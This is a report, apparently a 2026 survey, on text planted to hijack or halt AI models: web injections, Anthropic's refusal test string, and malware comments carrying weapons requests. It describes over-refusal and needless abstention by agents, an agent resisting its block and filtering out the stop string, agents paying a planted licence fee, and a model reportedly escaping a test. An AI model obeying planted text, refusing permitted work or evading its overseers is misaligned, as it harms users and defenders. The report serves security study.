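The error template and the endless phrase appear on about the same number of pages, but the template is on only five hosts and the phrase is on more than a thousand. At least 733 of the phrase's hosts must come from the scanning services, because Common Crawl had only 285 hosts with injections of any kind. The scanning services found about one affected page per host, compared with 34 in Common Crawl.

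The endless phrase also has nearly the same counts as the X-LLM header, which appears 1,022 times on 1,017 hosts, so these are probably the same cases. One configuration copied across many servers could explain them, though the study found no evidence of coordination.

Page counts better show how often an agent will encounter planted text, while host counts better show how many site owners chose to plant it. Job boards and marketplaces are an exception for host counts, because each advertiser may have written their own text. In Common Crawl, 25 hosts held 2,124 cases in material such as job advertisements.

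Planted text tends to stay up. Khodayari and colleagues looked for older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already carried an injection.

### Out of sight

| Where the text was | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | 51% |
| Structured data, which describes a page to search engines | 1,996 | 13% |
| Comments in the page's code | 675 | 4% |
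| Other page metadata | 221 | 1% |
| Page elements that the styling conceals | 2,703 | 18% |
| Page elements that a visitor can see | 236 | 2% |
| Page elements that were gone or unreachable by January 2026 | 1,669 | 11% |

Browsers don't display anything in the first four rows. The text is meant for machines, and human visitors would find it odd or alarming. Headers and structured data are also convenient because an owner can add text there without changing the page's design. When people put an instruction in the page itself, they usually hid it, most often by giving it nearly the same colour as the background or by covering it with something else.

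Text in these places may not reach the model either. As trackr.live notes, headers can't affect an assistant if its software never passes them on. Extractors commonly drop comments too, as Saxton's did. So a large share of the 15,387 cases would not affect a chatbot that receives only a page's extracted text.

### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 different instructions at random, each with a page that carried it. They had 13 models summarise the pages in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials, and checked every reply by hand.

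| Format | Model followed the instruction | Model failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models (up to 8 billion parameters) followed 8.0% of the instructions in plain text, while the other groups of models followed 2.4% to 3.4%. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, followed the instructions in 5 of their 800 trials across all formats.

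Page structure may help a model notice that something is odd about the text. In HTML, an instruction to output random numbers might sit inside a block hidden by the styling. Extracting the text removes that clue, so the instruction looks like any other sentence on the page. Saxton found that hidden text got through every extractor he tried.

Errors complicate this explanation because some HTML pages and full responses were too long for a model to process, so those trials failed before the model could obey or refuse. Leaving out the failed trials raises the rate for HTML only from 1.1% to 1.4%, still well below the rate for plain text. But small models failed most often and were also the most likely to obey, so the adjusted rate may still be too low. The snapshots are better evidence because few of them caused errors.

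Some formats may also have omitted some instructions. A header normally appears only in the full response, and a snapshot may leave out text that the page doesn't display. If that happened often, the rates understate how often models follow the instructions they receive.

Switching from plain text to HTML would have done more harm than good for anyone running these models. In 1,300 trials per format, it cut obeyed instructions from about 51 to 14 but raised failed summaries from about 9 to 264. Models that can process longer pages would presumably do better.

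The closed models pointed out the planted text in 25.1% of their trials and the small models in 4.8%. In six trials, a model identified the planted text but still followed its instructions.

The test covered one simple task, and most of the instructions were crude. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a more carefully made trap that the security company Zscaler found on a live site. A page posing as documentation for a programming library told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. In Zscaler's own tests, 4 of 26 models paid. The instruction fitted the agent's task, which may be why it worked better than a demand for random numbers.

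### Two scans that found very little

In October 2026 Signals Corps, which sells security for AI agents, published scans of two places where a site can leave text for AI systems. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, examined the headers of 217 million page responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September collection, and found 7,959 sites that sent a header aimed at AI. Just 30 sites sent an injection attempt, and 22 of those sent pranks. The company's other scan covered llms.txt, a file that gives language models a short guide to a site. Two of 113,457 sites had an injection attempt in theirs.

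Khodayari and colleagues found header injections on about 1,640 hosts, compared with Andrews's 30, and most of the gap probably comes from differences between the samples. Andrews used only Common Crawl, where Khodayari and colleagues found text planted by site operators, in headers or anywhere else, on just 179 hosts. Andrews's sample had 18% as many pages, and 18% of 179 is 32. This comparison is rough, because the number of affected sites doesn't grow in proportion to the number of pages, but it gives no sign of a real decline.

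The count also depends on which headers are included. Of the sites that sent a header aimed at AI, 7,271 were only pointing agents to another resource, such as their llms.txt file, while 30 were trying to override the model.

The same problem affects counts of llms.txt files, which range from four to about 3,900 depending on the definition. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 of these files. A word search put ten in the most serious category, and the researchers read all ten and found that four were genuine. One of the four asked the AI model reading it to become a catgirl, and another told it to bark like a dog. Three of the six false matches were technical material about how language models work. The search also found 102 files with promotional instructions and 3,793 with mild steering, such as a request to focus on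 certain pages.

Under the strict definition, the llms.txt rates are one file in 146,000 for Common Crawl and one site in 57,000 for Signals Corps. Both are very uncertain because they are based on only four and two cases. Khodayari and colleagues' rate of one host in 87,000 falls between them. Automatic tools write at least two thirds of these llms.txt files, so many owners have probably never edited theirs.

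Andrews also tested whether headers affect an agent. Three Claude models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did not by default act on test headers they came across during everyday jobs such as checking that a site was up. In nine further runs, the user asked the models to do whatever the site directed, and they obeyed the headers in seven.

It is hard to say whether planted text is becoming more common. Google repeated its search on several Common Crawl collections and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no totals, so the increase may be from a very small base.

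### What a search for phrases misses

Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. Their search could miss disguised wording, languages other than English and text inside pictures, and it would miss instructions that a server sends only to AI agents. Andrews found 136 sites whose headers labelled the visiting crawler as an AI bot, so some servers already tell AI bots apart from other visitors, which this method requires.

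Strings that trigger a filter without containing an instruction are a larger gap for anyone interested in denial of service. The phrase list would probably not match them, and the reviewers would have rejected any matches because they weren't instructions. The same method would also miss much of the material from the earlier experiments, including gibberish blocker documents and passages that only suggest an answer is unknown.

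Andrews noticed two sites whose headers contained strings named after Anthropic's test triggers, the kind of string that the software engineer Kyle Kingsbury had used against Claude. Two sites are too few to show how common these strings are, and the scan covered only headers, not page text. The low compliance rates in the summarising test don't apply to these strings.

### Why site owners plant text, and the case against it

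About four in five of the Common Crawl cases were in material that the site's operator controls. trackr.live cautions that a plugin or an intruder could have added the text, so this doesn't prove the operator wrote it. But many of the instructions include a motive that fits an operator.

Some owners object to AI companies taking their work or their visitors' information. Across all three sources, 2,051 cases were copyright demands, spread over 357 hosts, and 2,141 were attempts to protect personal information, spread over 1,501 hosts. Other owners try to catch bots by adding requests to their forms, forums and job advertisements for an AI reader to include a phrase in its reply that would expose an automated sign-up or job application.

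Site owners usually refuse crawlers with a robots.txt file, but compliance is voluntary, and Khodayari and colleagues note that AI agents don't consistently obey it. An owner whose refusal has been ignored may feel entitled to make scraping more expensive or less useful. Google found one site that lured AI readers to a page that never finishes loading because it keeps streaming text. Planted text often stays up for a year or more, so even text that rarely works could cause many failures on pages that agents visit often.

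The main objection to planted text is that it can affect a person's own assistant as well as a company's scraper. An instruction to stop with an error affects any model that follows it, including one that a customer has asked about opening hours. Site owners often do want to treat AI crawlers differently depending on their purpose. AnswerIndex found that 16.8% of leading sites block GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, but only 6.7% block the company's search crawler. Google also found pages with instructions that would try to delete all the files on the user's computer if an agent followed them. That would harm a visitor, and probably not the company that annoyed the owner.

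Planted text also does little to stop scraping. In the summarising test, models followed about 1.6% of the instructions across all formats. A program that only saves pages for later training doesn't follow instructions, so it can copy the page, including the planted text. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that planted text causes friction but doesn't give owners control. Even a well-meaning AI company can't tell from a demand for random numbers what the owner would allow.

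They would prefer a standard, enforceable way for owners to state their wishes. Owners can already state AI preferences in robots.txt, but few do. According to Cloudflare's *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?*, 78% of the popular sites it checked have the file, mostly written for search engines, and 4% use it to say how AI companies may use their content. A scraper that ignores robots.txt will ignore these preferences too.

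## September 2025 to May 2026: the test string that stopped Claude

Anthropic's documentation contained a string, meant for testing, that always made Claude refuse. The string also worked when Claude read it in a web page or a file, so people could use it to end someone else's session. Unlike the researchers who attacked Llama Guard, they didn't have to search for text that the model would reject.

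### A test for a rare event

When a classifier cuts off a reply from Claude, the developer of the program using it has to supply a message for the user, decide what to do with the partial reply, and reset the context. In September 2025, Anthropic's page about these refusals gave a sample response whose text was just "Hello..", with no message to show the user.

Code for rare events often contains mistakes because it hardly ever runs. A developer's ordinary test questions won't trigger a classifier. A request that breaks Anthropic's rules might, but not reliably, and few companies would want to send such requests from their own accounts. The test string let developers get a refusal every time by sending one harmless line.

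Anthropic had a second string for testing another rare event, in which its safety systems encrypt part of Claude's reasoning. A program that continues the conversation may have to pass the encrypted part back unchanged. AWS's *Thinking encryption*, from Amazon's documentation for customers who use Claude through its cloud, still gave the string in March 2026. The string was poorly suited to stopping Claude, because the model can still answer after part of its reasoning is encrypted. Nick Frichette reports in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that it also did not work reliably in limited tests on several models.

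### How far the antivirus comparison goes

Antivirus customers similarly need to check that a scanner works without putting a real virus on a computer. The usual tool is the EICAR test file, a harmless file with a fixed string that scanners flag by design. Someone in *blocking claude*, a thread on the forum Tildes, compared Anthropic's string to EICAR's, and so did an AI agent that had run into Anthropic's.

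Claude's test string had the same purpose as the EICAR file but a wider effect. A scanner that finds the EICAR file typically blocks or isolates that file, and the computer keeps working. Claude's test string ended the whole conversation, including any work unrelated to the file or page containing it.

The agent also noted that people run EICAR on their own scanners, whereas a stranger had planted Anthropic's string. That is a difference in how people used the strings, because anyone can send an EICAR file to somebody else. A scanner is supposed to react to files from outside, so it is working as intended when it reacts to a stranger's test file. Anthropic's string was a developer's request for a practice refusal, and it should have had no effect when it came from anyone else.

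The string worked because it reached Claude in the same stream as all the other text Claude read. The telephone network had the same problem with the 2,600-hertz tone half a century earlier. The Tildes commenter suggested that Anthropic could ignore the string when it arrived in a tool result, such as a fetched page, and react only when a developer sent it as a prompt. That would have kept the test and removed most of the danger, although some programs also paste untrusted text into their prompts.

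### From the documentation to a blog

Frichette credits Austin Parker with the first post about misusing the string. In January 2026 Lizzie Moratti, posting as morattisec, wrote that it "breaks Claude", apparently even when a user just linked the documentation page with Anthropic's instructions for testing Claude and asked what the string was.

Moratti also noticed that Claude became unwilling to open web addresses after being asked about such strings, and guessed that this was a safeguard to keep people from finding undocumented ones. Claude may just have been wary of the questions. Moratti also worried that someone could put the string in a malicious program to stop Claude from analysing it. Frichette's page later listed a case of malware that did this.

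Kyle Kingsbury, who blogs as Aphyr, was getting a lot of spam written by language models, so he added the string to every page of his blog. When he asked Claude about one of the pages, the chat paused with a notice that the safety filters of Sonnet 4.5, the model he was using, had flagged the chat.

Kingsbury also found that Claude often said it was downloading a page when it was using a stored copy shared between users, so he expected the string to take a few days to have its full effect. He found that the string worked in only some parts of a page. Frichette's statement that the string could cause a refusal from any part of the context is therefore true only when the string reaches the context in a form the system recognises.

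Kingsbury's post does not say whether the spam decreased. The string could only stop spammers whose software had Claude read the page first, and those spammers could switch to another company's model or remove the string. It also stopped Claude from answering legitimate readers who asked about the blog, which is the usual objection to text that site owners plant.

One reader complained that publishing the trick would lead somebody to release a tool that strips the string out. Kingsbury replied that anyone who wanted to keep the string secret should ask Anthropic to remove it from the documentation. Another reader expected Anthropic to do that and restrict where the string worked within about two days, but it took months.

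### Why one reading could block every later turn

The string stayed in the history that an application resends with each request. Suppose a user asks about three different things, and the page that Claude fetches for the second question contains the string:

| Request | What the application sends | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First question | Answer |
| 2 | First question and answer, second question, fetched page | Refusal |
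| 3 | All of the above, third question | Refusal |
| 4 | All of the above, third question in other words | Refusal |
| 5 | First question and answer, third question | Answer |

Rewording the third question makes no difference. The fifth request works because the application has removed the second question and the page that came with it.

An ordinary classifier refusal can persist in the same way, but the classifier's result might change as the conversation around the text changes. The test string was meant to give the same result every time, whatever the conversation.

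Frichette points out that several people may share one conversation history, as in a group chat with an assistant. One of them could then stop the assistant for everyone with a single message. If the application stores the conversation and reloads it the next day, the assistant stays stopped until someone finds and deletes the message.

### Why a review could end before it began

Lukasz Olejnik, in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, considers systems that use a model to review documents or source code. In many of them, the model reads the material first and then decides which checks to run:

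1. The program gives Claude a document and asks what to check.
2. Claude would normally reply with tool calls, for example to compare the document with a company policy, and the program would run them.
3. If the document contains the string, the reply ends before the first tool call, so no check runs and the program collects no evidence.
4. The program receives a reply that has ended, with no error and no tool calls waiting. A finished review can look just like this.

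After a refusal, a program that treats an empty list of problems as a pass will pass the document without a review, while one that requires a positive result from each check will hold it for a person. A program can distinguish a refusal from a review that found no problems by reading the refusal code, but the developer has to include that check. In November 2026, Anthropic's batch processing service still listed a refused request as having succeeded.

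An attacker whose own activity is under review has more to gain from stopping the model than one who only wants to annoy a stranger. Frichette gives the example of a customer on a shared service who forces refusals in their own sessions so that an automated compliance check can't examine them. An attacker can also learn from a refusal that the service runs on Claude, which helps in planning other attacks.

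Frichette demonstrated that Claude stopped when it read a file containing the string. Olejnik's review system is hypothetical, and neither author reports that anyone got a document past a real company's checks this way. But the scenario requires only an ordinary programming mistake. Olejnik notes that alarming words in a document can sometimes cause a refusal too, but less predictably, because the result depends on context and the provider's policies.

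### The agent on Wikipedia

The best-documented use of the string against someone else's agent was on Wikipedia in March 2026. *TomWikiAssist*, a post on the Wikipedia blog The Wikipedian, describes it most fully. An account called TomWikiAssist had been editing articles on AI safety and forecasting and had created several new ones. On 6 March volunteers flagged its writing as AI-generated, and the account then confirmed that it was an AI agent built on Claude. Wikipedia did not allow people to generate new articles with AI, and nobody had asked for approval to run the agent as a bot.

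An editor posted the test string on the account's talk page, where editors leave each other messages. The agent went quiet, and another editor blocked the account. The blocked agent could no longer edit articles, but it could still write on its own talk page.

Less than a week later, the editor who had blocked the agent asked there what its purpose was, in case it was still running. The agent answered at length the next day. Someone posted the string again, but this time the agent carried on. It wrote a complaint accusing an editor of harassment, partly for using the string, and asked uninvolved editors to consider filing it formally. It then lost access to its talk page as well.

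The agent, TomWikiAssist, gave its own account of the first attempt in *The Refusal String Attack*. Because an AI wrote the account, its details need more caution than a human witness's would. According to the account, a program ran the agent on a schedule, the session ended each time the agent fetched the talk page, and finding the cause took twelve hours.

The search took so long partly because there was no error message. A session stopped by the string looked the same as one stopped by a timeout or a bug. The first clue was a series of usage policy violations in the logs, which suggested that the agent had done something wrong. The agent and its operator therefore removed the Wikipedia task, but sessions kept stopping, so the talk page seemed not to be the cause.

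The program had saved the string in its context from earlier runs, so the agent encountered it even without visiting Wikipedia. The operator eventually cleared the saved context and changed the code to replace the string with harmless text before the model received it. Both steps were needed because the old copy would probably have kept stopping the agent, and the next visit to the talk page would have brought in a new one.

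The technical explanation agrees with Anthropic's documentation, which says that a refusal persists until the application resets the context. The change to the code also has independent support. The Wikipedian reports that the editor whom the agent had accused found evidence in the software's public history that the operator changed the code between the two attempts. Only the agent's post supports the twelve-hour figure.

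The agent's writing is also selective. An earlier post, *The Interrogation* (2026), calls the block fair and objects to editors' questions about who ran the agent. The Wikipedian notes that the post leaves out the complaint. The operator, Bryan Jacobs, told a reporter he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience.

### Did the string work?

That remark comes from Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026), which drew on 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. Gizmodo writes that the string "didn't work" and only irritated the agent, which is true of the second attempt but leaves out the first.

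The mistake is easy to make because nearly all the text a reporter could quote came from the failed attempt. When the string worked, it ended the agent's session, so the agent said nothing. After the failed attempt, the agent was still running, and it complained on Wikipedia, wrote a blog post and warned other agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Malwarebytes quotes it as saying that it had named the string on the talk page as "a prompt injection technique".

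There is good evidence that the first attempt worked. The agent fell silent after an editor posted the string, its operator then changed the code to handle it, and the same trick failed afterwards. The silence alone would be weaker evidence, because the block came at about the same time and could also have caused it.

The agent later wrote that the attack needed "no injection", apparently because the agent had fetched the text itself. But indirect prompt injection normally works through fetched text, so the agent's first description was better. Unlike most prompt injections, though, the string gave the model no instruction to follow.

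The string did little to protect Wikipedia, because the block had already ended the agent's work on articles. It kept the agent off its talk page for a few days and, if the agent's account is right, also broke sessions that no longer had a Wikipedia task. The agent says it responded by submitting a filter for the string to the public code of NanoClaw, the software it ran on, so that other people's agents could ignore the string too. Kingsbury's reader had predicted something like this.

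### Reports about the word "OpenClaw"

OpenClaw is a program for running AI agents continuously. (The Wikipedian names it as TomWikiAssist's software, but the agent named NanoClaw in its post.) Around the end of April 2026, several Claude Code users reported that a mention of OpenClaw in a project's change history could end a session or cause extra charges. When one user typed only "hi" in an almost empty project, the session disconnected immediately and their usage meter went to 100%. Another user got an error message that their extra usage had run out, but their meter did not jump. Others tried the same thing and saw nothing unusual.

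The background was a dispute over prices. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that in early April Anthropic stopped customers from using flat-rate subscriptions to run OpenClaw and similar tools. Customers could still use Claude with these tools if they paid by usage. To enforce this, Anthropic had to recognise which requests came from these tools.

Anthropic confirmed a billing bug in a closely related case involving a different name. Thariq, a Claude Code team member who posts as trq_, promised everyone affected a full refund and credit equal to a month's subscription. According to Everything-PR, Anthropic attributed the bug to how it detects outside tools and how Claude Code copies information about a project's changes into the system prompt. Text in a project could therefore make an ordinary request look as if it came from a tool the subscription did not cover.

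The OpenClaw reports probably have the same cause, since they also involve a project's history and unexpected charges. Anthropic does not seem to have explained them separately. The mixed results could mean it had already changed the check or that the check applied only to some accounts. The users were testing their own projects, so this was a false positive, not an attack. But several saw that the author of a public project could have used the check to use up the allowance of anyone who opened that project in Claude Code.

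### How the string disappeared

By May 2026 Anthropic had disabled the test string, according to Frichette, who now keeps the page about it as a historical record. Newer models may have stopped reacting to it slightly earlier. In late April a user who tried the string on Opus 4.7 reported that the model continued the conversation and could repeat the string.

The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Streaming refusals*, the page that had contained the string, no longer includes it or the sentence about testing. Most of the rest is unchanged, including the advice to reset the context, because real classifier refusals still work as before. The November version has no test string either. The second string was gone by April, when Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* described encrypted reasoning but gave no way to trigger it.

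Anthropic seems to have done this without an announcement. Its release notes for developers, *Claude Platform* (2026), list changes as minor as a new limit on the length of one tool's output, but have no entry on either string up to 2 June. Misuse is the obvious reason for the removal, though Anthropic does not appear to have given one.

In a change listed in the notes for 2 June, Anthropic stopped charging for a refused request if Claude had not yet written anything. Until then, planted text could make an agent with a long history run up a bill for requests that produced no answer.

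Anthropic's change ended the problem for all developers. Frichette had argued that the string was a risk developers created by mixing untrusted text into their prompts, not a vulnerability in Claude. Developers who ignored refusal codes did make the damage worse, but even careful ones could only filter the string out or recover after a refusal, and each had to do so separately. The change also removed a simple way for developers to test how their programs handle a real refusal.

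In a web collection from September 2026, Andrews found two sites still sending strings named after Anthropic's triggers, at least four months after the main string had stopped working. The sites' owners may not know that it no longer does anything.

Some people would like AI companies to build in a stop string deliberately. In *where are the token level llm kill switches*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant thought the main benefit would be stopping unauthorised copies of a model inside the company that made it. Another asked what would happen if the string leaked and malware authors put it in files that they didn't want models to read. The reply was that the string should ideally stay secret. The surrounding software should also report a special reason for the stop, so that a person scanning the file would know to remove the string or use a different model. Anthropic's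 test string was public and returned the same code as a genuine refusal, so TomWikiAssist's logs showed policy violations when the agent had only read its messages.

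## June to November 2026: malware and false warnings that provoke refusals

Many programmers and security companies now have a language model check suspicious files. A model can often explain what a program does even when its author has scrambled the code. But it also reads text in the file that has no effect on the program, and since 2025 malware authors have been adding text meant for the model.

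An early example is a malicious program that an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded in June 2025 to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware. According to *In the Wild* (2025), by the security company Check Point's research team, the program contained a message telling any AI model to forget its instructions, act as a calculator and reply that it had found no malware. Check Point gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither followed the message. The program gathered private files but only printed them on the screen, so it seemed unfinished, and its author may only have been experimenting.

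Someone had made a similar attempt before this one, which Check Point Research took for the first of its kind. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a script from January 2025 that gave an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top (a note that the computer skips when it runs the code) contained a message to AI models that the script was harmless and only generated prime numbers. Over the next 15 months, at least four other people or groups copied the comment word for word into nine scripts of their own.

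Fetterman, who works for Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, studied 84 malware samples that contained text for AI models. The best techniques got the attacker the desired result in about 35% of test runs. This figure covers all kinds of planted text, so it doesn't measure how often such text causes a refusal. Fetterman calls the effect inconsistent, but adding a comment takes so little effort that this success rate is still worthwhile for an attacker.

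### Worms with text about weapons

A message asking a model to call malware safe works only if the model believes or obeys it. In June 2026, security companies found malware containing text that seemed designed to stop the model from giving any verdict.

The malware was a version of Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that spreads copies of itself). It steals access keys from programmers' computers and uses them to publish infected versions of software packages. Raj (2026), in *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens*, reports that on 8 June the attackers took less than a minute to publish infected versions of six Python packages for biology and machine learning. The worm's JavaScript file began with a 99-line comment written to look like a classified briefing. The comment included a statement that all safety rules were suspended and a request for instructions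 for making biological and nuclear weapons. The malicious code followed on line 101.

The attackers presumably wanted the request to trigger a safeguard and had no interest in getting the instructions. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security company Socket, which thinks the comment targets scanners that give the start of a file to a language model without marking it as untrusted. Such a scanner might refuse, get confused or reach a conclusion before it gets to the malware. Socket adds that older methods still work, such as searching for known patterns or watching how a program behaves.

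ESET mentions that StepSecurity, another security company, found an earlier approach still in use in the same broader campaign. The message it found told models to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean.

Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* (2026) gives an estimate of 37 Python packages and 106 JavaScript packages in the campaign, and SecurityWeek counts 471 malicious artifacts across the two public libraries, PyPI and npm. Nobody has shown that the text about weapons helped the worm spread. Within 30 minutes, PyPI had quarantined all six packages that Raj describes, after Raj's company, Endor Labs, reported them. But stolen data had begun to arrive in the attackers' account within about 20 minutes, so even a short delay in scanning could help them.

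### One file and several models

In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026) tested a Shai-Hulud file from npm on several models. Cohen works for JFrog, which sells tools for managing and securing software packages. The file also opened with text about weapons in the style of classified documents, followed by scrambled malicious code.

JFrog used the models as customers do, in chatbots, through APIs, inside Claude Code, and on its own computers. Claude's safeguards blocked the analysis every time, however JFrog supplied the file. Gemini's safeguards blocked it through the API, but the Gemini chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a copy of the Chinese model Qwen running on JFrog's own machine read the whole file and pointed out both the planted text and the malicious code.

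Cohen watched the blocked replies as they appeared and saw the model start to describe the suspicious code, and even the planted text, before a refusal replaced the unfinished analysis. The models that gave no verdict had not mistaken the file for a safe one. A safeguard separate from the model had reacted to the subject of weapons, so the model's skill at recognising malware made no difference. ChatGPT's name filter had likewise deleted replies that were already on the screen. Gemini's two results also suggest that the outcome depended on the safeguards around the model.

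Cohen argues that wherever the text appears in a file, it would trigger a safeguard that checks the whole file. The top is still the best place for the attacker, because an agent that reads the file in pieces may stop before it reaches any code.

JFrog tested one file, and Cohen doesn't say how many times it ran each test or which versions of the models it used. Cohen also expects the results to change as companies adjust their safeguards. Cohen doesn't report a test of the same file without the planted text, which is a bigger problem because the file was real malware, and Claude sometimes refuses to work on malware that contains no text about weapons.

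*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study from April, found that Claude Opus 4.6 refused in all three attempts when given readable code that included working malware functions, as did the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But planted text that did nothing in the program, including text about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, had no effect on Opus 4.6, which identified it as dead code or prompt injection in all seven tests.

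This may still be consistent with Cohen's explanation, even though here the malware caused refusals and the text about weapons did not. When the malware in the case study was scrambled, Opus 4.6 unscrambled it and didn't refuse. The code in JFrog's file was scrambled too, so the planted text is the more likely cause of the refusals there. The text in the two studies may also have differed a lot, and JFrog may have used a newer Claude model with stricter safeguards.

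A little more evidence supports Cohen's side. Tom's Hardware reports that someone on X gave a file from the campaign to Claude Fable and got a notice that the chat had paused, though it calls the test "by no means scientific". A better test would run each model many times on four files: the malware with and without the text, and a harmless program with and without it.

### GuardBreaker in Ukraine

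In August 2026 ESET disclosed that UAC-0099, a hacking group aligned with Russia, had used the same idea against a target in Ukraine. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker. Markovic (2026) reports in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* that the group typically attacks transport and energy organisations and has passed targets on to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

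The script downloads and installs another malicious program, MATCHBOIL, which only this group uses. The hackers had added a comment containing a short request for help making a nuclear weapon. ESET believes they wanted an AI scanner to stop at the comment before reaching the malicious code.

ESET doesn't report that the comment stopped a scanner or that the target used one. It infers from the comment that the group thought the target's defences might include an AI system. In other recent attacks, the group also checked whether common analysis tools were running, so the comment may have been another routine precaution. The comment was also far shorter than the worm's 99 lines. In the 2024 tests on Llama Guard, surrounding text seemed to weaken the effect of a planted phrase, so one sentence in a script may often fail to trigger a classifier.

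GuardBreaker is therefore good evidence that a serious group considered the trick worth trying, and no evidence of how well it works.

### Do strict safeguards help attackers?

Some security researchers argue that AI companies' safeguards now do more harm to defenders than to attackers. Their best-known example involves no planted text. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company tried to use commercial language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own machines.

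Forlini (2026), in the Fortune article *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, as saying that the safeguards "actually impaired defensive security". Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Fortune that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. Delangue's business is built around open models, so he has a commercial interest in this argument. Hugging Face was milder in its own disclosure, saying that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

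Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* makes the fullest case that strict safeguards on commercial models greatly hinder defenders and hardly slow attackers. When a model refuses, an analyst has to do the work by hand, and the delay may be very harmful during an attack. Attackers can choose an open model with few restrictions, and according to the paper, these models have closed most of the gap in reasoning ability. Cisco Talos wants security teams to control the safeguards on the models they use.

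The Hugging Face example is a little weaker than Cisco Talos suggests. Cisco Talos writes that changing models delayed the response, but Hugging Face mentions no delay and says its AI analysis took hours rather than the usual days. The incident also shows that models without safeguards can do damage. According to Cisco Talos, the attacker was an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test for which OpenAI had removed its safeguards.

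*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) provides better evidence that refusals are a wider problem. It analysed 2,390 prompts from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Models were more likely to refuse legitimate requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload". Refusals were most common for some of the most important tasks, including analysing malware and securing systems. Models were also more likely to refuse students who said they were authorised defenders, a claim that an attacker could also make and that a model cannot check.

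The usual reply is that a refusal is dangerous only if the surrounding software counts it as a pass, as Olejnik's hypothetical review system might. Cohen agrees and adds that simple rules could have caught JFrog's file without any model, because a package that supposedly contained only type definitions was set to run a program on installation. Cohen also considers the planted text itself a warning sign. There is little reason for a legitimate package to include a request for a nuclear weapon, so text meant to hide a file can draw attention to it.

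This is a good answer to malware that gets through because a model refused to read it. The fault there is mainly in the pipeline, since models also fail to answer for many innocent reasons, such as a timeout, and none of these shows that a file is safe. It helps less when someone needs the analysis itself. Hugging Face didn't mistake the refusals for a clean result, but it still couldn't use the models it had chosen. Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* similarly points out that sending refusals to a person takes time, which may let an attacker finish. ESET warns that attackers could also cause such delays on purpose, by steering AI agents towards actions that need human review.

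The dispute also mixes up two kinds of safeguard. The log at Hugging Face triggered rules about hacking, whereas the worm's text was meant to trigger rules about weapons. Even if an AI company relaxed its hacking rules for verified security firms, their scanners could still stop at text about nuclear weapons. To fix that, the safeguard would have to distinguish the user's request to check a file for malware from the request for a weapon inside the file. ChatGPT and the Gemini chatbot managed this with JFrog's file, so a commercial product doesn't have to drop its safeguards to analyse such malware.

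AI companies are also under pressure to make their safeguards stricter. Forlini reports that in June 2026, a month before Sacks's complaint, the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of two Anthropic models after receiving reports that people could get around one model's safeguards on hacking tasks. A company that loosens these safeguards for defenders may therefore have to show that attackers can't use the same exception.

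### False warnings in documents

An agent may also stop when it reads a warning that has nothing to do with weapons or malware. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, published in November, Xiao (2026) planted false warnings in material that agents read during office tasks, such as reviewing a document and sending it to colleagues. Abstention, the agent's decision not to carry out an action, is right if the document really is confidential but needless if the only reason is a stranger's false claim.

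Xiao used AgentAbstain, a set of paired tasks in simulated workplaces. The agent should act in one task of each pair but not in the other, which contains a real problem. Xiao added a notice of an urgent compliance hold to the tasks in which the agent should act. The notice prohibited any action until someone had cleared the item. Xiao changed nothing else, and the official records still showed that the agent could go ahead.

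The notice was not well disguised. In the document tasks, it said it came from an unverified outside inbox and nobody had checked it against any official register.

The attacker could write only in places that outsiders could plausibly reach, such as the text of a document or a notes field. Xiao began with 63 task pairs and confirmed that the agent would see the notice in 51. In the other 12, the software discarded the added text. Orders in the retail tasks, for instance, had fixed fields with no room for a free-form note.

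Xiao then ran each task with the ordinary instructions and with an added instruction to put caution first. These are the shares of the 51 pairs in which the agent completed the original task but failed when the false warning was present:

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told to put caution first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

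Gemini went from the best result to the worst. Without an attack, it completed 96% of the original tasks under both sets of instructions, so a developer who tested the cautious version that way would have seen no change.

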